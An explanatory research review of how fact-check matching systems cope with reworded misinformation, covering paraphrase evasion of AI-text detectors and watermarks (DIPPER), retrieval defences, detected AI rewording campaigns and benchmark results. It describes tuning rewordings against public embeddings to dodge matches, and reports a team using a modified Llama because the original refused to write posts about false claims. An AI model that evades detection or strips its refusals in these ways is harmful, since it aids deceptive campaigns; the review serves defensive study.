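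A good normalizer might turn either the grandmother post or C into "Drinking warm lemon water cures the flu in two days". This sentence contains eight of A's ten words, while C contains only four. The normalizer, a language model, can thus undo another model's rewording by writing in the plain style that fact-checkers use, without recovering the original wording.

The rewriting can also change the claim. The grandmother post reports one person's recovery, but the normalizer turns it into a general statement about a cure. Even the fact-checkers' versions, which are the competition's model answers, are sometimes poor. In one post, a user complains that decades of research have produced no vaccine for HIV, cancer or the common cold, and asks how a COVID-19 vaccine could take less than a year. The model answer is that vaccines for those illnesses "should deter you" from getting the COVID-19 vaccine.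 This omits the post's main point, that those vaccines do not exist.

### Asking a language model directly

A system can also ask a language model whether a post and a candidate fact-check match. Full Fact words the question as "Do these two claims mean essentially the same?" It never asks its models whether a claim is true, because that depends on facts outside the two sentences. Full Fact also found that a generative model needs far fewer labelled examples than its earlier system, which makes it easier to add languages. KInIT, in *Fact-Check Retrieval Using Causal LLMs*, says such models can "better handle contextual nuance" than embedding models. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues tested seven of them in 20 languages in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*.

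The model should answer yes for C and no for "eases". But if the archive contains only a fact-check of the broader claim "hot lemon water cures the flu", an accurate model could reject the match with A because the two claims differ in meaning, even though that fact-check also refutes A. It would be better to ask the model whether evidence that refutes the checked claim would also refute the post.

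### VIGINUM's test on ChatGPT rewordings

Richard and colleagues tested whether embeddings could recognise messages that a machine had reworded. They took 300 short texts from collections of disaster tweets, French book reviews and news headlines. ChatGPT rephrased the texts and made copypasta versions with small changes, such as added emojis or hashtags. DeepL translated the texts into other languages. This gave 3,000 pairs of each kind. For comparison, the researchers drew 3,000 random pairs of different messages from the same collections.

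The distance between two messages was the angle between their embeddings divided by 180 degrees, so 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. With a cut-off of 0.33, the Universal Sentence Encoder separated pairs with the same meaning from random pairs with precision and recall of 99.2%. An OpenAI embedding model scored lower, at 95.2%, mainly because it was worse at recognising translations.

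Those results are very good, but the comparison was easy. The distance threshold of 0.33 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.51. That is enough to separate a reworded headline from one picked at random, but it would also count "eases" as a match and, going by *D3lta*'s scores, a negation. The test shows that ordinary machine rewording leaves a message much closer to its original than to unrelated messages, but not that embeddings can tell a rewording from a similar claim that needs a different verdict.

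The researchers then applied the method to Twitter accounts that had promoted Venezuelan government messages, using posts from the first half of 2021. To limit false alarms, they tightened the cut-off to 0.2, a cosine similarity of about 0.81. Among 21,071 tweets, they found 9,381 pairs of copypasta, 7,887 translated pairs and 1,047 reworded pairs. Nobody had labelled the true rewordings in advance, so the number the method missed is unknown.

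### Krishna and colleagues' search of stored outputs

The best-known early demonstration comes from research on detecting AI-written text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER. They trained it on pairs of different English translations of the same passages from foreign novels. A user can set how many words DIPPER changes and how much it reorders the text.

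Paraphrasing with DIPPER defeated most of the detectors tested. DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of machine writing, caught 70.3% of the original passages from one language model but only 4.6% after heavy paraphrasing. Both figures are for a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts. Detection of watermarks, hidden patterns that a model adds as it writes, fell from 100% to 57.2%.

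In the researchers' defence, which ignores style, the company that runs a language model stores everything the model writes and flags any suspicious text whose similarity to a stored item exceeds a threshold. The researchers tested this on two stores of 15 million machine-written texts each. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrases of texts in the style of Project Gutenberg's books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. With only a million texts in each store, it caught 98.3% and 90.0%, so the store's size mattered much more for the Wikipedia texts.

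BM25, which compares words, was the better search method here, although this result is often taken as a success for matching by meaning. In a smaller test, with 9,000 stored answers from three models, BM25 found 95.2% of the most heavily paraphrased answers from one model, while an embedding method found 75.4%. BM25 also did better in the large stores. A long passage contains many names, numbers and technical terms that a paraphraser cannot easily replace, and BM25 gives these rare words extra weight. Unlike near-duplicate detection, BM25 also ignores word order.

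Later work mostly supports both halves of the result. *ARB* (2026), a review and benchmark of AI-text detectors, still lists paraphrasing as an established problem for them. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) found that searching a store works well after one round of paraphrasing but much less well after several. Krishna and colleagues had warned that repeated paraphrasing moves a text too far from its original meaning, so some of the texts that escape may no longer say the same thing and would be of little use to a propagandist.

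### How far the result carries over to fact-checks

In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, the database contained the source text of every paraphrase, and the two were similar in length. A fact-check archive doesn't contain the source text of a reworded claim. It holds a fact-checker's brief summary of what other people posted, such as "Posts say lemon water is a flu cure". The search therefore has to match two independent descriptions of a claim, rather than a text and its rewrite.

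Length is another difficulty. Most of the experiments used passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). When the researchers cut the paraphrases to 20 tokens, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of them, and its results levelled off only at around 50 tokens. A has ten words and C has fifteen. Embeddings may work better on texts this short, but the researchers tested the effect of length only on BM25.

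The two tasks also have different standards for success. The detector only has to find a stored item that is similar enough, so it succeeds even if the closest item is the wrong one. But a claim-matching system that picks the wrong item attaches the wrong fact-check.

Finally, the store of outputs is private. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that only the model's owner can run this defence, which Krishna and colleagues considered an advantage because attackers cannot build a copy to practise on. But fact-checks and many embedding models are public, so an operator could generate a hundred rewordings of A, score them against the published fact-check, and post only the lowest-scoring ones. This would work less well if the platform used a different embedding model, since a sentence far from A in one model may be close to it in another.

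## The case that wording is not the main obstacle

Some researchers doubt that rewording does much to help a false claim spread, even when the matching software misses it. They think false claims spread because people want them and because someone with an audience passes them on, so most of a thousand new versions of the lemon-water claim would go unread. They also think fact-checkers struggle more with crude tricks, such as real photographs presented in a false context, than with polished fakes.

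### Demand, attention and reach

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, the best-known statement of this view, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) call fears about generative AI and misinformation "overblown". They argue that a larger supply would increase the spread of misinformation only if it were scarce, or if many people wanted more than they could find. Neither seems to be true. False posts were easy to write before language models, they are rarely behind a paywall, and many attract no attention. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small and very active group consumes most of it. Members of this group are more likely to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, but they have no special access to misinformation.

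Simon and colleagues also cite an estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation. A simple calculation gives a similar range. Suppose 1 in every 100 news items people read is false. If they read 1% more reliable news, that adds 0.99 items, and they would have to read 99% more false news to match it. If 5 in 100 are false, they would have to read 19% more.

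A reworded claim also has to reach people. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that distribution is the main bottleneck for influence operations, and that generative AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to distribute. An operator with a thousand versions of A still needs accounts that people follow to spread them.

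After the 2024 elections, two of the 2023 authors broke the worry about quantity into three premises in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025): AI helps producers of misinformation more than producers of reliable news, people see the result, and it persuades them. They accept the first for the sake of argument and regard the second as the main obstacle, because attention is limited and voters already get more messages than they can read. On the third, they cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections.

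They concede that AI-generated content could matter more where few other messages circulate, and that propagandists may replace some crude fakes with polished ones because realistic fakes are easy to make. Simon and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the evidence comes mainly from elections and from rich democracies with competitive media. It may not apply to health rumours forwarded in private messages in countries with few trusted news outlets, and fact-checking tiplines deal with many such rumours.

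The argument from demand has a more basic problem when applied to claim matching. Limited demand restricts how far a claim spreads, but it doesn't ensure that people who see the claim also see the fact-check. Suppose people's interest in the lemon-water claim is fixed, and posts making it get a million views in a week. If all the posts repeat A word for word and the platform labels every copy, every view comes with a fact-check. If the posts are all reworded instead, each gets the same number of views, and the software recognises 60% of the posts, then 400,000 views lose the label, although nobody has seen any more misinformation than before.

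The distribution argument provides a partial answer, because views are usually very uneven. If *v_i* is the number of views of post *i*, the share of views that carry a label is

*(sum of v_i over labelled posts) / (sum of v_i over all posts)*.

Suppose there are 1,000 posts, and ten of them get 90,000 views each while the other 990 share the remaining 100,000. Staff who label only those ten by hand cover 90% of the views, so the operator would gain very little by rewording the other 990. If all 1,000 posts had equal audiences, labeling ten would cover only 1% of the views. The harm from a missed match therefore depends on how many people see the post, which ordinary recall does not measure.

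### The objection from apparent consensus

Many small posts can also have an effect together. *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveyed 21 AI researchers, policymakers and disinformation specialists. They thought deepfake video had immediate "shock" value, but saw mass-produced text as the systemic risk because it could create a "synthetic consensus", particularly in politics. The opinions of 21 people are weak evidence. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports the same finding as the result of its own team's survey, so it does not add independent support.

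Still, the experts identified an effect that the argument from demand leaves out. A reader who scrolls past forty comments in favour of lemon water may conclude that many people believe in it, without looking for misinformation or reading any of the comments closely. The AIPasta study found a small effect of this kind, but it was not clearly larger than the effect of copying.

*Industrialized Deception* also cites an argument by Ferrara that verification has become prohibitively expensive compared with generation. That comparison is most worrying if someone has to verify every post separately. If checking A takes two eight-hour days and matching applies the result to 1,000 posts, the work averages about one minute per post. If matching finds only ten of them, the average is more than an hour and a half. How much rewording adds to the work of verification therefore depends on how well the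 matching works.

### People were already rewording claims

Politicians, newspapers and translators reworded false claims long before chatbots could. Designers of matching systems had to deal with this before anyone used a language model to evade their systems.

Human retelling may be harder to match than machine rewording. Someone who half remembers A might write, "My sister-in-law swears lemon in hot water shifts a cold in a day or so." That changes the illness, the deadline and the strength of the claim, and it may need a different fact-check. A model told to preserve the meaning usually keeps all three. The AIPasta rewordings, for example, stayed close to their originals in meaning. A system that can match loose human retellings should therefore match most paraphrases that preserve meaning. It might still miss paraphrases that an operator has selected for their low matching scores, since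 people retelling a claim don't choose their wording that way.

People also replace one false claim with another. Simon and colleagues argue that the particular content of misinformation matters less than the broad narrative it supports, which makes demand for it easy to satisfy. Someone who wants to hear that doctors are hiding simple cures will accept a garlic cure as readily as a lemon one. A fact-check of the lemon claim does not refute the garlic claim, and matching by meaning should not connect the two. An operator therefore does not need clever rewording to avoid an existing fact-check and can simply switch from lemon to garlic. Even a perfect matching system would not help fact-checkers with the new claim unless someone had already checked it.

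### How investigators caught three rewording operations

In August 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, identified 37 sites that used language models to rewrite and republish articles from major news outlets. It found them because they had published the models' error messages, such as a refusal to rewrite copyrighted material. The sites seem to have wanted advertising revenue. They rewrote ordinary news, so most of their articles would have had no fact-check to match.

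DC Weekly was a propaganda site that looked like an American news outlet, but a BBC report exposed it as part of a Russian operation. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of the site by Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, who collected nearly 23,000 articles from April to November 2023. At first, the site mostly copied articles from far-right and state-run outlets with little editing. From about 20 September, it used an AI model to rewrite them, sometimes with instructions to criticise American support for Ukraine or to favour Republican politicians. Daily output more than doubled, and the range of topics nearly doubled.

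The BBC had exposed the site, and its operators had accidentally published prompts along with the articles, which let the researchers date the change. The rewritten articles kept the facts and media of the originals, so the researchers could trace many of them back to Fox News or Russian state media. This supports the case for systems that match by meaning, although a long news article contains far more detail to match than a short post does. The researchers compared articles with their sources, not with fact-checks, so the study does not show how many of the false claims had already been refuted.

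They also showed 880 American adults articles about the invasion of Ukraine from before and after the change. Agreement with the articles' arguments and the perceived credibility of the site did not differ significantly between the two sets. For this operation, AI made articles cheaper to produce without making them noticeably more or less convincing. That fits Simon and Altay's view, but because participants were given the articles, the experiment could not measure whether the additional articles reached readers.

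*PromptPasta* (2025), by the American company Alethea, describes the closest known case to the endlessly reworded posts that people fear. Alethea found at least 400 accounts on X that posted model-written variations on the same messages, which it calls PromptPasta, mostly in support of officials in the second Trump administration. Over 90 days the network averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account. Every post was a reply to someone outside the network, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original appeared, and none contained links or images.

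The variation in wording was limited. Posts about Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, kept calling her "honest" and "transparent", and some replies in the network were identical. Alethea writes that the changes in phrasing made the wider network harder to detect, because its software, Artemis, easily matches identical posts. Alethea does not report how many more accounts Artemis would have found if the text had been copied, so the size of the effect is unknown.

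Other evidence exposed the network. Most of the accounts had been created in batches on the same dates, and some shared profile pictures. They posted mainly on weekdays during American business hours. One account published what looked like an error message from a model. Alethea got exactly the same message from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Alethea did not treat the match as conclusive. Other posts misspelled Leavitt's first name or used the hashtag #Trump2021. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, but nobody has established who ran the network.

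A database of fact-checks would have helped little against most of these posts. "Leavitt is honest and transparent" is an opinion, and Full Fact's definition of a claim excludes personal beliefs. Some replies agreed with posts about alleged vaccine injuries. The claim that needs a fact-check may then be in the original post, so software that examines only the reply may find nothing to match. A few posts did make factual assertions, for example that the financier Jeffrey Epstein had worked for Israeli intelligence. Alethea was investigating coordination and did not compare these assertions with existing fact-checks.

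The network's accounts could also reach the audiences of news organisations and influencers by replying to their posts, without building audiences of their own. Alethea thinks this may have been the purpose of the replies, but it does not show how many people read them or changed their minds. The operators did not have full control of the message. After the US Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release an Epstein "client list", some accounts defended the decision and others attacked it.

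Alethea has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells Artemis, and its report ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. On its website, Alethea tells communications teams that they can no longer rely solely on traditional media monitoring. This interest is more reason to doubt the predictions about future campaigns than to doubt that the network existed, because others can check the creation dates and repeated pictures.

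### Pictures, video and Full Fact's count

Much of the AI-made misinformation that fact-checkers deal with is not text. Full Fact worked with the University of Westminster to analyse 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the United Kingdom saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* describes the material as videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. Only the chatbot statements in this list are text, and a chatbot's wrong answer to a question is quite different from a campaign that rewords a claim to avoid detection.

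The researchers judged that 94 of the 112 items (84%) gave a substantively false or misleading impression and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They then used a model of harm to assess what each item might lead to, from financial loss to social unrest. They found a substantive potential for such consequences in 46 items (41%) and little or none in the other 66. These are judgements about potential harm, not evidence that harm occurred, and some of the possible consequences, such as gradual changes in social and political attitudes, would be very hard to measure.

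Full Fact also reports, in *What's the harm?* (2026), that AI-generated false content is now "nearly a quarter of everything we fact check". This figure describes one British organisation's work and does not measure the share of online misinformation that AI produces, or the share of claims that someone has reworded with AI. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and they are likely to choose a striking fake video seen by millions.

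Perceptual hashing can find a reposted picture whatever its caption. But an image generator can make a new picture of the same invented scene each time, with a new hash. A system would then have to match pictures by what they show, as it can match sentences by what they mean.

Many of these fakes also make claims that nobody has checked before. In another investigation, Full Fact found Facebook pages that combined AI images of British politicians with invented heartwarming stories, including one in which Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, was kind to an animal. Some commenters believed it. Meta removed some of the most prolific accounts after the investigation. Matching can help with reposts of a story that has already been fact-checked, but the pages can keep inventing stories about different events, which the earlier fact-checks don't address.

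### What the counts leave out

All this evidence comes from operations that someone caught, often because of careless mistakes. NewsGuard's method could find only sites that had failed to delete error messages. Leaked prompts revealed DC Weekly's use of AI, and batches of accounts created on the same day helped expose the PromptPasta network. An operator who reviewed each post and used older accounts with separate histories would be much less likely to appear in such reports, so the known campaigns may be more careless than campaigns in general.

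Full Fact's counts have a related gap. A fact-checker who examines a video usually has to ask whether it is real, and so finds out whether AI made it. A fact-checker who examines C needs medical evidence and has no reason to ask whether a person or a model chose the words. Fact-checkers can therefore check AI-reworded text without recording it as AI-generated. The prominence of images and video in these counts is good evidence of what fact-checkers recognise as AI-related, but weak evidence that AI-reworded text is rare.

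The missing evidence also doesn't prove that large, successful rewording campaigns exist. Simon and Altay could reply that a campaign that reached millions of people would probably attract attention however varied its wording. This argument is more convincing for posts that many people see and discuss in public than for thousands of small replies or messages in private groups.

### Where the three views part

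Researchers can at least partly test the main questions behind this disagreement. One is how much, if at all, rewording lowers match rates when the system compares meanings. Those who expect detection to fail reason mainly from systems that look for copied text, while the builders of semantic tools expect the drop to be small. Another question is whether a reworded claim that escapes a semantic tool is still the same claim. An operator who has to weaken "cures the flu" to "helps with the flu" to avoid a match is no longer spreading the original claim.

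False matches are also a problem. A platform could lower its threshold until it caught nearly every rewording, but it would then put warnings on harmless posts about hot drinks. Finally, a correct match changes nothing unless a platform or newsroom acts on it. Simon and his co-authors would add that even a prompt label may do little for readers who were already looking for the claim.

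## How well systems match claims that people have reworded

Claims that people have reworded can test whether a system matches by meaning, and researchers have collected tens of thousands of examples. A claim-matching dataset links posts to the fact-checks that answer them. The poster and the fact-checker each put the claim in their own words, so a system's score on these pairs measures how well it handles ordinary human rewording.

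### The first datasets

Shaar and colleagues built the first two datasets for *That is a Known Lie*. One links 768 statements from American political debates and speeches to 16,636 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The other links 1,000 tweets to 10,396 claims from Snopes. In a sample of 100 PolitiFact pairs, 48 were too different in wording for simple string matching. One pair links "Hillary wants to give amnesty" to the checked claim that Hillary Clinton "wants to have open borders". A politician could want either without the other, so one claim could be true and the other false. Shaar and colleagues required only that the checked claim help to verify the statement, as judged by PolitiFact's journalists.

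Counting words worked better than comparing embeddings in these tests. When the systems compared each statement with the checked claims, BM25, which counts words, had a MAP@5 of 0.41 on PolitiFact and 0.60 on Snopes, while the best embedding model had 0.37 and 0.53. A reranker that used both kinds of score reached 0.59 and 0.78, so each method must have found pairs that the other ranked too low.

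The CheckThat! competition took up the task next. The first round on this task, which Barrón-Cedeño, Elsayed and colleagues describe in *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (2020), covered only English tweets, and the organisers added Arabic a year later. On the 2021 English tweets, *CrowdChecked* (2022) reports a MAP@5 of 0.75 for a word-based search and 0.79 for sentence embeddings, which had by then moved ahead. The winning team combined word counts, embeddings and a reranker. *Overview of the CLEF–2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (2021) reports that the team finished 13.4 points above the baseline, which puts its score at about 0.88.

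Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021), in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, studied messages from WhatsApp tiplines and public groups in English, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil. They counted two messages as a match if one fact-check could address both. In one matching pair, both messages warn that barbershops spread the coronavirus. One says a barber's napkin touches at least five noses, and the other says the barber rubs four or five people's noses with a towel.

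Annotators labelled 2,343 pairs, and the researchers tested how well a similarity threshold could separate matches from the rest. They scored this with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. The embedding model that Meedan had trained for these languages reached 0.88 in English but only 0.57 in Tamil, even with the best threshold for each language. The researchers reviewed 89 of its errors and found 65 missed matches and 24 false ones. Most of the false matches were between messages that shared some claims but not others.

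More than twelve fact-checking organisations used the resulting system on their tiplines. It grouped messages automatically only when their similarity exceeded 0.95, and suggested less similar pairs to staff.

### MultiClaim

These datasets were small or covered few languages. *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much broader one, MultiClaim. It contains 205,751 fact-checks by 142 organisations in 39 languages, and 28,092 posts from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in 27 languages. Of the 31,305 links between posts and fact-checks, 4,212 are between different languages.

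The researchers found the links by following the addresses that ClaimReview records for items under review, and by searching the text of fact-checks for links to Facebook and Instagram posts. Where a platform had put a warning on a post, the warning showed which fact-check applied. The researchers checked 100 links by hand and found none wrong, but in 13 cases part of the claim was in a picture or video and was missing from the text.

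Both methods can find only posts that a fact-checker or a platform has already noticed. Pikuliak and colleagues acknowledge that harder cases may be missing, and the rewordings that everyone overlooked are the ones that matter here. Suppose 100 posts repeat a claim and fact-checkers notice 60 of them. A system that matches 58 of those 60 would have a measured recall of 97% on a dataset like this. If it matched only half of the other 40, its true recall would be 78%.

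A fact-checker might also copy phrases from the post under review, which would make matching artificially easy. Pikuliak and colleagues tested for this by comparing posts published before their fact-check with posts published after it, which the fact-checker could not have copied. The best model had a success@10 of 80% on both groups.

Across all posts in the same language as their fact-check, the best embedding models ranked the right fact-check in the top ten 83% of the time, averaged over languages, compared with 78% for BM25. For links between languages, the figures were 56% and 39%. Both methods used machine translations into English, which helped BM25 a great deal. On the original texts, BM25 found only 62% of the same-language links and 6% of the cross-language links. Part of BM25's same-language improvement with translation comes from Thai and Burmese, which do not put spaces between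 words. Machine translation probably also removes some variation in wording, because it can turn several expressions in one language into the same English phrase.

Success peaked for posts of about 500 characters and was lower for very short ones, so sentences like C, with 75 characters, may be harder to match. The best model succeeded on 72% of posts about COVID-19, compared with 83% of the rest, probably because fact-checkers had written thousands of very similar articles about the pandemic, any of which could push the right one out of the top ten.

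In many such cases the other articles would have been just as useful. The researchers had six systems propose fact-checks for each of the 87 posts that had a valid text link, then judged all 3,390 proposals by hand. They accepted 719 as valid and useful, but only 96 were in the dataset. Counting all the valid ones raised the best untrained model's success@10 from 0.70 to 0.93, and BM25's from 0.67 to 0.85. The published scores therefore understate how often a system finds something useful. They also seem to understate the advantage of embeddings over word counting, although with only 87 posts the margins of error are 5 to 10 points.

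### SemEval-2025 Task 7

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 31 teams tried to improve on these results. The teams trained their systems on MultiClaim, and the organisers tested them on new posts dated up to March 2024, collected in the same way but from more fact-checkers and, for the first time, from Telegram. The monolingual track had 4,276 test posts in ten languages, including Polish and Turkish, which the organisers had not announced in advance. In the crosslingual track, systems had to search 272,447 fact-checks in all the languages together for matches to 4,000 posts.

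The measure was success@10, the share of posts with a correct fact-check among the first ten results. Every post had at least one correct fact-check, so the score doesn't reflect how often a system returns fact-checks for posts that match none.

A post can differ greatly from the checked claim it matches, as one pair from the data shows. A German user jokes that anyone who believes in elections must also believe that the public order office cleans the kitchen. An attached image contains the claim that, under an "occupier statute", voters accept the foreign administration only by taking part in elections, and that a turnout below 50% would make the statute invalid. A fact-checker linked the post to the claim "Deutschland ist ein besetztes Land" ("Germany is an occupied country").

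The two German texts share only the words *ist* and *ein* ("is" and "a"), which are so common that BM25 gives them almost no weight. The English translations have the more similar words "occupier" and "occupied", but a word search matches them only if it strips the endings. The post never names Germany. A reader can guess the country from the language, but not once the post is translated. Pikuliak and colleagues give a similar example, a claim that schools will reopen on 18 January, which makes sense only to someone who knows that the original was in Bengali and so probably about Bangladesh.

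Human "rewordings" in these datasets often go well beyond paraphrase. The German post, for example, assumes, rather than restates, the checked claim that Germany is occupied, and adds a rule about turnout. If Germany is not occupied, the post is wrong, but Germany could be occupied without any such rule. Full Fact accepts this one-way relation for some purposes. C repeats A's cure, illness and deadline, so it should be much easier to match than the German post.

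The table compares BM25, working on English translations, with the top-ranked team, PINGAN AI, which published no description of its system.

| Test | Fact-checks to search | BM25, success@10 | Top team, success@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual, average of ten languages | 583 to 145,287 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| English | 145,287 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Polish (not announced) | 8,796 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Thai | 583 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
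| Crosslingual | 272,447 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The best systems handled human rewording much better than BM25, which searches for shared words. Among the 500 English posts, BM25 missed 125 and the top team missed 42. But comparing embeddings was not enough. Two of the organisers' three baseline embedding models did worse than BM25 on the monolingual test, scoring 0.73 and 0.57. Many of the better teams trained their models further on the competition's own pairs, often adding difficult non-matches. A complex design was not always necessary. One team translated everything into English, retrieved 50 candidates and had a large language model rerank them. Another used a single embedding model on the original texts, without reranking. Both scored 0.938.

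The average of 0.96 overstates how well systems perform because it gives every language equal weight. A search for ten results among 583 Thai fact-checks is far easier than one among 145,287 in English, and English is closer to what a large platform faces. The crosslingual score of 0.86 also needs qualifying, because 36% of the test pairs are in the same language and another 44% link Hindi posts to English fact-checks. The organisers included the same-language pairs so that a system could not gain by ignoring fact-checks in the post's own language. The score is therefore little evidence of how well systems would match, for example, a Turkish post to a French fact-check.

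A score of 0.96 is also odd, because Peng and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the links in MultiClaim depend on a picture or video, so no system could properly recognise those claims from text. If the new test set is similar, the best systems must have found many of these fact-checks anyway. Pikuliak and colleagues had suggested that this can happen when the post and the fact-check mention the same person or place. A system can then put the right fact-check in its top ten because the subject matches, without identifying the claim.

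### First place and tenth place

Results are much weaker when only a system's first suggestion counts, which matters for a platform that labels posts automatically and cannot read through ten suggestions as a journalist can. *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Abootorabi, Ghahramani Kure and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both the first suggestion and the top ten on the competition's development data. BGE-M3, a widely used embedding model, ranked a correct fact-check in the top ten for 79% of monolingual posts when it worked on English translations, but ranked one first for only 45%. For crosslingual posts, the figures were 50% and 22%. Training raised the monolingual figures to 83% and 53% for one version of the team's own system. Some of the first suggestions counted as errors must be valid fact-checks that the dataset does not list, so the true figures are higher, but nobody has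 measured by how much. The team finished 21st in the monolingual track, and the leading systems would presumably have ranked a correct fact-check first more often.

Self-reported scores call for caution. *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Azadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 92% on monolingual posts and 85% on crosslingual ones for the team's best system, but the team scored 55% on both in the official test. Its English score was also lower in the official test (62%, compared with 85% in the paper), so the two languages that the organisers had kept secret do not explain the difference.

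The two papers also report different results from rewriting a post before the search, a step that claim normalization relies on. Azadi and colleagues had language models summarise the posts first. With the better of two summarisers, the average success@10 of one search model fell from 0.81 to 0.74. They think the summaries made different claims look more alike. Abootorabi and colleagues had GPT-4o combine each post with the text from its image into one coherent version, and BGE-M3's crosslingual success@10 rose from 0.50 to 0.55. The results may differ because a summary can drop the name or number that distinguishes one fact-check from similar ones, whereas Abootorabi and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the whole meaning.

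Matching systems remain weak in languages with less training data. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) notes that most studies still focus on English and a few other well-supported languages. When Vykopal and colleagues had language models judge matches directly, the models also did poorly in less-supported languages, and translation into English helped.

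### Grouping claims in 2026

More recent work tries to group all the versions of a claim at once instead of searching for each post separately. *MultiClaimNet* (2025), by Panchendrarajan, Míguez Pérez and Zubiaga, supplied three datasets of such groups. In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) further trained BGE-M3 on 28,000 matching pairs from the largest dataset. The training claims were mostly about politics and the 42,400 test claims were mostly about COVID-19, so the model could not succeed by memorising topics.

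The errors of the original BGE-M3 show that wording still affects embedding models. In one case, it split versions of a single claim into three groups, partly because some said "heart attack" and others "heart poison", and partly because they were in different languages. A wrong split like this is equivalent to missing a rewording. On the COVID-19 claims, the extra training reduced wrong splits by a quarter, from 8,474 to 6,383. Wrong mergers, which group claims that need different fact-checks, also fell slightly, from 3,495 to 3,258, so the model connected more rewordings without confusing more claims. On the two smaller datasets, splits fell by 35% and 43%. These are real gains, but they fall short of the paper's conclusion that Claim2Vec corrects "the majority of split errors". Error rates stayed higher in languages such as Dutch, Czech and Hebrew than in English, Spanish or Arabic.

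Claim2Vec groups the short claims that fact-checkers write, which are tidier than posts. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga leave the search for fact-checks to future work. To build the answer key for the large dataset, an automatic search proposed pairs of neighbouring claims, and three language models then judged each pair. If two versions of a claim were too different for the search to pair them, the key may list them as separate claims, and a system that correctly joined them would lose points.

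In 2026, CheckThat! added no newer results on retrieving earlier fact-checks. Its three tasks were finding the scientific paper that a post alludes to, checking claims about numbers and dates, and writing a full fact-checking article. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) still list the search for earlier fact-checks as a step in the process, and they write that people repeatedly reword claims already proven false.

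### Posts written by language models

The posts in MultiClaim date from before 2023. ChatGPT had been available for only a few weeks by then, so people wrote nearly all the posts. The newer SemEval test posts run to March 2024, so a model may have written a few of them, but the dataset does not record this.

To get more training data, Benchert, Meßlinger and colleagues (2025), in *CAIDAS at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, gave fact-checks to a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and had it write a matching social media post for each. They used a modified version of the model because the original often refused to write posts about false claims. Adding the generated posts to the training data raised success@10 only slightly, from 0.887 to 0.895 in the monolingual track and from 0.729 to 0.745 in the crosslingual track.

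The team's explanation is that the machine-written posts were too easy to match. Their average cosine similarity to the corresponding fact-checks was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for real posts, which also varied more in length and meaning. This fits the idea that human retelling is harder to match than machine rewording. However, the model was given the fact-checker's own sentence and was not told to avoid its words, as an operator trying to escape a match could tell it to do.

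## Experiments that reword claims by machine and measure the matching

A real post differs from its fact-check in many ways besides wording, such as length, missing pictures and additional claims. To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers have to reword a known message, change nothing else, and compare the results. Two groups have done this with OpenAI's models, and one ran the reworded claims through working fact-check searches.

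### Counting letters and comparing meanings

Richard and colleagues, whose embeddings recognised altered messages with precision and recall of 99.2%, also measured how much the same messages differed letter by letter. They used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of letters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a value between 0 and 1:

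*d(x, y) = lev(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)*.

(The formula printed in their paper subtracts this fraction from 1, which would make identical texts the furthest apart. Their explanation and their threshold fit only the version given here.)

They remove spaces, punctuation and emojis and ignore capitals before counting, which leaves 45 letters in A and 53 in B. B only adds the eight letters of "breaking", so the distance between them is 8/53, or 0.15. The number of edits needed to turn C into A is more than half the length of C.

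The software labels a pair copypasta if the distance is below 0.31. Otherwise it compares the embeddings. If the meanings are close, it labels the pair a rewording when both messages are in the same language and a translation when they are not. On the 12,000 pairs made with ChatGPT, DeepL and random sampling, it correctly classified over 98% of the translations and unrelated pairs, and over 93% of the copies and rewordings.

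At least 93% of ChatGPT's rewordings therefore differed from their originals by more than the letter threshold, so a system that compared only letters would have missed them. Comparing meanings missed less than 1% of all the altered messages. The test was slightly unfair to letter matching, because Richard and colleagues set the letter threshold to separate copies from rewordings, and a looser threshold would have found more rewordings.

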